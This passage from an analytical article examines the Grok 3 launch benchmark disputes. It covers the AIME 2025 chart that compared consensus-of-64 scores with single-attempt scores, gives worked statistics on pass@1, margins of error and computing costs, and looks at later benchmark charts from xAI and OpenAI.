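Grok 3 also appeared on the arena in two versions. On 20 February, Singh and colleagues encountered "early-grok-3", chocolate's name after the launch, in 20 of their 116 battles. By 9 March they were also encountering "grok-3-preview-02-24", whose name suggests it dates from a week after the launch. The 1402 score belongs only to the early version, as its name on the leaderboard showed.

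The resemblance to Maverick is therefore limited. Nobody has reported that xAI tuned chocolate for arena voters and then shipped something else. The newer Grok 3 also scored above 1402 in March, whereas Meta's public model did far worse than the one Meta had advertised. If subscribers received something close to the February preview, arena voters would probably have liked it at least as much as chocolate. Nobody has documented which version the app was running on launch day.

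In July 2025 Business Insider reported that xAI had used contractors to try to raise Grok 3's position on a coding leaderboard, according to a secondhand account by AI CERTs. Workers on Outlier, a platform owned by Scale AI, allegedly supplied prompts resembling the tasks in WebDev Arena, LMArena's contest for building web pages. Critics called this "hillclimbing", meaning training towards a particular test, while LMArena's chief executive considered it normal model development. The projects concerned a different leaderboard and came to light five months after the launch, so they are not evidence that xAI did the same with chocolate.

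## The AIME 2025 chart and the cons@64 dispute

The AIME chart dispute was also about repeated tries, in this case at exam problems. Grok 3 (Think)'s 93.3% came from letting the model answer each problem 64 times. On the same chart, the score for o3-mini-high, OpenAI's small reasoning model at its highest effort setting, came from single attempts.

### One attempt or sixty-four

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it can solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. Pass@1 is the share of problems it solves with one attempt at each, and testers usually average it over several runs. Under cons@64, short for "consensus at 64", the model attempts each problem 64 times and only its most common answer counts.

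Suppose an exam has four problems, and a model solves them in 100%, 60%, 40% and 20% of its attempts. Its pass@1 is the average, 55%. Under cons@64, the model is certain to get the first problem right and nearly certain to get the second, since about 38 of its 64 answers should be correct. On the third, only about 26 should be correct, but that is still easily the largest group if the wrong answers are scattered over many different numbers. On the fourth, suppose the model makes the same mistake half the time. That wrong answer gets about 32 votes and the correct one about 13, so the model gets the problem wrong. Its cons@64 score is therefore about 75%, with no change in its mathematical ability.

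Consensus is a legitimate way to use a model, because finding the most common answer doesn't require the answer key. A looser rule would count a problem as solved if any of the 64 attempts was right. In the example, that rule would give a score of almost 100%, but a user who didn't already know the answers couldn't tell which attempts were right.

Cons@64 takes 64 times the computation of a single attempt, but the attempts can run in parallel, so the wait need not be much longer. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) describes a project that tests models on mathematics competitions as soon as the problems are released. In that project, one run through a competition cost an average of $1.92 with o3-mini-high and $24.06 with OpenAI's older o1. At those prices, 64 runs would cost about $123 and $1,540.

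### What the chart showed

Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy* gives both kinds of score for xAI's models and traces OpenAI's figure to MathArena, which does not use majority voting:

| Model | Single attempts | Consensus of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 (Think) | 77.3% | 93.3% |
| Grok 3 mini (Think) | 82% | 90.8% |
| o3-mini-high | about 86.7% | not shown |

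Both Grok models score higher than o3-mini-high when measured by the tops of the bars, but lower on single attempts. The smaller Grok beats the larger one on single attempts but loses to it on consensus. The larger model gained 16 points from the extra attempts and the smaller one about nine, presumably because the larger model's mistakes were more scattered.

xAI did mark the extra attempts. Each Grok bar had a lighter section on top, but viewers of the livestream had trouble telling what it meant. On 18 February an X user called wh wrote that "if" the light blue part was a best-of-N score, Grok 3's reasoning was inherently at about the level of o1. The researcher Nathan Lambert also asked what the shaded regions showed, in Interconnects' *Grok 3 and an accelerating AI roadmap*, published the day after the launch. The written post of 19 February answered the question: xAI attributed the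 93.3% to its "highest level of test-time compute (cons@64)", test-time compute being the computation a model uses while answering. That is adequate disclosure for a specialist, but the post's text gave only the consensus score, and a reader had to go to the chart for the 77.3%.

Subscribers who pressed the "Think" button presumably got one attempt, so the 77.3% was the better guide to the performance they could expect. *Grok 3 Scales Up* describes another mode, "Big Brain", that used more computation, but xAI did not say whether that meant 64 attempts.

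### How many problems, and how much luck

The 2025 AIME consisted of two exams with 15 problems each. According to *USA* (2026), a paper on training language agents that uses the AIME as a benchmark, students took the first on 6 February and the second on 12 February. xAI wrote that the AIME had come out on 12 February, which, read literally, describes only the second exam. The reported score of 93.3% doesn't show whether xAI used one exam or both, because it could be 14 out of 15 or 28 out of 30.

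Grok 3 mini's 90.8% is more informative because it does not correspond to a whole number of problems out of 15 or 30. It does match 109 out of 120, so xAI may have averaged several rounds of consensus, either four rounds of 30 problems or eight of 15. The chart still most likely covered both papers, because the MathArena score beside it did.

If Grok 3's score covered only the second AIME 2025 exam paper, the comparison would have been worse than the critics thought. *o3-mini tops the AIME 2025 math leaderboard* reports an early MathArena score of 80% for o3-mini-high, which probably comes from the first exam paper alone. If so, o3-mini-high must have scored about 93% on the second to average 86.7% over both. Its single-attempt score on that paper would then equal Grok 3's consensus score.

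Even with 30 problems the exam is a blunt instrument. Balunovic and colleagues ran each model four times, giving N = 120 answers, and calculated the 95% margin for a score p as:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/N)

For o3-mini-high, this gives 86.7% plus or minus 6.1 points. Balunovic and colleagues' problem-by-problem comparison put its AIME rank somewhere between 4th and 24th among 51 models. For Grok 3's 93.3%, the same formula with one consensus answer per problem gives a margin of about nine points if the score covers 30 problems, and nearly 13 points if it covers 15. The formula is rough for scores this close to 100%, but Grok 3's 6.6-point lead amounts to only two problems out of 30.

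The single-attempt gap, which favors o3-mini-high, is more reliable. xAI had at least 64 attempts per problem, and if it averaged them all, Grok 3's 77.3% reflects little run-to-run luck. Its 9.4-point deficit to o3-mini-high is then probably more than chance, at least on these problems. Grok 3 mini's deficit of under five points could easily be luck.

xAI made a good choice in using a new exam. Balunovic and colleagues found that many models scored 10 to 20 points higher on the 2024 AIME than human results on the two exams would predict, which suggests contamination. They also found similar versions of eight of the 2025 problems online, but these were mostly easy problems and made little difference to the results.

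### The accusation and the reply

The public quarrel began on 20 February, when Boris Power, who led applied research at OpenAI, complained on X that xAI's developers had incentives to "cheat and deceive in evals". He wrote that o3-mini was "better in every eval compared to grok 3", though he granted that Grok 3 was "genuinely a decent model". Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, replied the same day, "Completely wrong. We just used the same method you guys used", and attached a chart for the 2024 AIME. LatestLY's *Grok 3 Benchmarks Misleading* (2025) reproduces both posts.

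Another OpenAI employee objected more narrowly that xAI had compared its own models' consensus scores with a single-attempt score for o3-mini-high. This accusation is the valid one. xAI could have avoided it by ranking the models on single attempts, or by running o3-mini-high 64 times itself. OpenAI had begun offering the model to outside developers on 31 January, and at MathArena's prices the 64 runs would have cost xAI about $120.

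Power's own summary went too far. *Grok 3 Scales Up* reports that Grok 3 mini, without the extra attempts, beat o3-mini-high on the 2024 AIME, on a test of graduate-level science and on a coding test. Power may have meant only the larger Grok 3, but xAI launched the two together and put both on the chart. "Cheat" is also a strong word, since the chart included the less flattering scores.

An X user called Teortaxes redrew the comparison, and readers took the new plot as an attack on whichever company they favoured. He joked that it was really "DeepSeek propaganda", referring to the Chinese company he supports. He thought Grok looked good in the plot and that o3-mini-high's supposedly single attempt deserved more scrutiny because of the computation behind it.

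### OpenAI's earlier charts

Babuschkin was right about how the charts were drawn. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the post that introduced o1, used solid bars for pass@1 and a shaded region for a majority vote over 64 samples. Two months before Grok 3, Lambert noted in Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* that people commonly missed what the shading in those charts meant.

But OpenAI had given both single-attempt and consensus scores for every model in its comparison. On the 2024 AIME, consensus raised GPT-4o's score from 9.3% to 13.4%, o1-preview's from 44.6% to 56.7% and o1's from 74.4% to 83.3%. Readers could compare the models on either measure, and o1 scored highest on both.

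The o3-mini chart is closer to xAI's, since it set a single-attempt score beside consensus scores. In that post OpenAI (2025) drew its older models in grey and the new ones in yellow, and explained that the grey shaded regions showed the majority vote of 64, so the extra attempts went to the models that o3-mini was supposed to beat. o3-mini-high scored 83.6% in a single attempt, just above the 83.3% that o1 reached with 64. Data Phoenix made this objection to Babuschkin's defence, and it is a good one, because the mismatch in xAI's chart favoured xAI's own new model. LatestLY, relaying an article by the technology site TechCrunch, called OpenAI's earlier charts similarly misleading, which seems too harsh on the o3-mini chart, though readers could easily misunderstand it.

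OpenAI's figures for o1 give a rough idea of how o3-mini-high would have scored with 64 attempts. Consensus removed about a third of o1's errors on the 2024 exam, and the same proportion would raise o3-mini-high from 86.7% to about 91% on the 2025 exam. Consensus removed about half of Grok 3 mini's errors and about 70% of Grok 3 (Think)'s, which would imply 93% and 96% for o3-mini-high. Grok 3's lead would therefore probably have shrunk to one problem at most, and it might have disappeared.

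### The missing computing cost

Matching the number of attempts would not have made the comparison completely fair, because one attempt can be short or long. MathArena's results for the same OpenAI model at different effort settings make the point:

| Model and effort | AIME 2025, single attempts | Average cost of one run |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, low | 48.3% | $0.34 |
| o3-mini, medium | 76.7% | $0.92 |
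| o3-mini, high | 86.7% | $1.92 |
| Grok 3 mini, low | 65.0% | $0.10 |
| Grok 3 mini, high | 81.7% | $0.34 |

All five scores are pass@1, yet changing the effort setting changed o3-mini's score by 38 points. This supports Teortaxes' complaint. Lambert had raised the same problem the day after the launch, writing that without exact details nobody knew the inference cost of the models on xAI's charts. According to Data Phoenix, others in the dispute argued that a benchmark comparison is fair only if it accounts for the computing budget.

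Grok 3 mini looks much better when the models are compared by cost than it did in the dispute. At its high setting, it could make five or six attempts for the price of one by o3-mini-high, and a consensus of those might well have closed the gap. Sixty-four attempts would still have cost about eleven times as much as o3-mini-high's one. These costs are based on the prices companies charged developers, which may not closely reflect the computation used, and are averaged over slightly different sets of competitions. xAI published no cost for Grok 3 (Think).

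### The absence of o3

xAI also drew a complaint for leaving the full o3 off its livestream chart. OpenAI had announced that model in December 2024 but had not yet released it. One X user promptly posted a version of the chart with o3's scores added. Lambert noted that those scores were clearly higher than Grok 3's, but he still judged Grok 3 to be state of the art among the models people could use.

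Comparing Grok 3 only with released models was reasonable, since customers could not choose o3 and outsiders could not test it. But that comparison cannot support the slogan about the world's smartest AI, which made no exception for unreleased models. MathArena later tested o3 at high effort, and it scored 89.2% on the 2025 AIME with single attempts. The smaller o4-mini scored 91.7%, less than two points below Grok 3's score with 64 attempts per problem.

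### What outsiders could check

xAI had promised to offer both the standard and the reasoning models to developers in the weeks after the launch. When the models arrived, the larger one came without reasoning. The Decoder's *Grok 3 Mini turns up the heat* reported that only Grok 3 mini had it, at a low and a high setting. The testing firm Artificial Analysis still has a page for the missing model, *Grok 3 Reasoning Beta*, but in November 2026 it listed no price and no measured results.

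Outsiders never had a practical way to check either of Grok 3 (Think)'s scores. Someone with a subscription could have typed the problems into the app, but repeating the consensus test would have taken 1,920 separate conversations, 64 for each of the 30 problems. MathArena's published results do not include the model.

Independent tests of Grok 3 mini support xAI's single-attempt figure. MathArena measured 81.7% on the 2025 AIME at the high setting, with a margin of error of 6.9 points, against the 82% that xAI had reported. Epoch AI's *Grok-3 mini* reports a score of 78% on the OTIS Mock AIME, a practice exam in the same style with somewhat harder problems. These results don't prove xAI's figure, because developers may have received a later version than the one on xAI's chart, and its training could have included the AIME problems by then.

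MathArena also tested both small models on the HMMT, a harder competition run by Harvard and MIT students. Grok 3 mini scored 74.2% there and o3-mini-high 67.5%, the reverse of their order on the AIME. The margins are around eight points each, which suggests the two were about equally good at competition mathematics. The HMMT result contradicts Power's "every eval" claim if he meant the whole Grok 3 family.

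### How xAI's later charts compare

xAI's charts for its next model, Grok 4, also drew criticism. In 2025 xAI paid the research organisation Epoch AI to assess the model's mathematics and gave it full editorial control. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities* judged the model state of the art on exams like the AIME but called some of xAI's launch charts misleading. These charts included AIME and HMMT scores that Grok 4 achieved by running Python code, although students have to solve the problems by hand.

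One of the 2025 AIME problems asks for the number of ordered triples of positive integers up to 3⁶ whose cubes add up to a multiple of 3⁷. No model had solved it without tools when Epoch AI wrote its assessment, but a short program can count the triples. A score with Python therefore measures something different from a score without tools, much as a cons@64 score differs from a single-attempt score. OpenAI's *Introducing o3 and o4-mini* reported a Python score of 99.5% on the exam with single attempts, but warned readers not to compare it with scores from models without tools.

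Epoch AI also objected that xAI itself had graded Grok 4's proofs on the US mathematical olympiad, without much transparency, but noted that other companies did the same. It did not think these problems undermined the overall case for the model. On the AIME, Grok 4 no longer needed the extra attempts to score above 90%, as MathArena measured its score at 90.8% with single attempts.

By August 2026 xAI was presenting such comparisons more cautiously, at least for Grok 4.6. Onyx Digital Intelligence's *The table was honest* (2026), a blog post whose author had expected to find cherry-picking, describes a launch table with ten benchmarks and four models. Competitors had the best score on seven of the benchmarks. According to a footnote, xAI used the best available result for each rival, whether reported by the rival or by someone else. That rule favours the competitors, whereas the 2025 chart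 favoured Grok, but scores collected this way can still come from different numbers of attempts and computing budgets.
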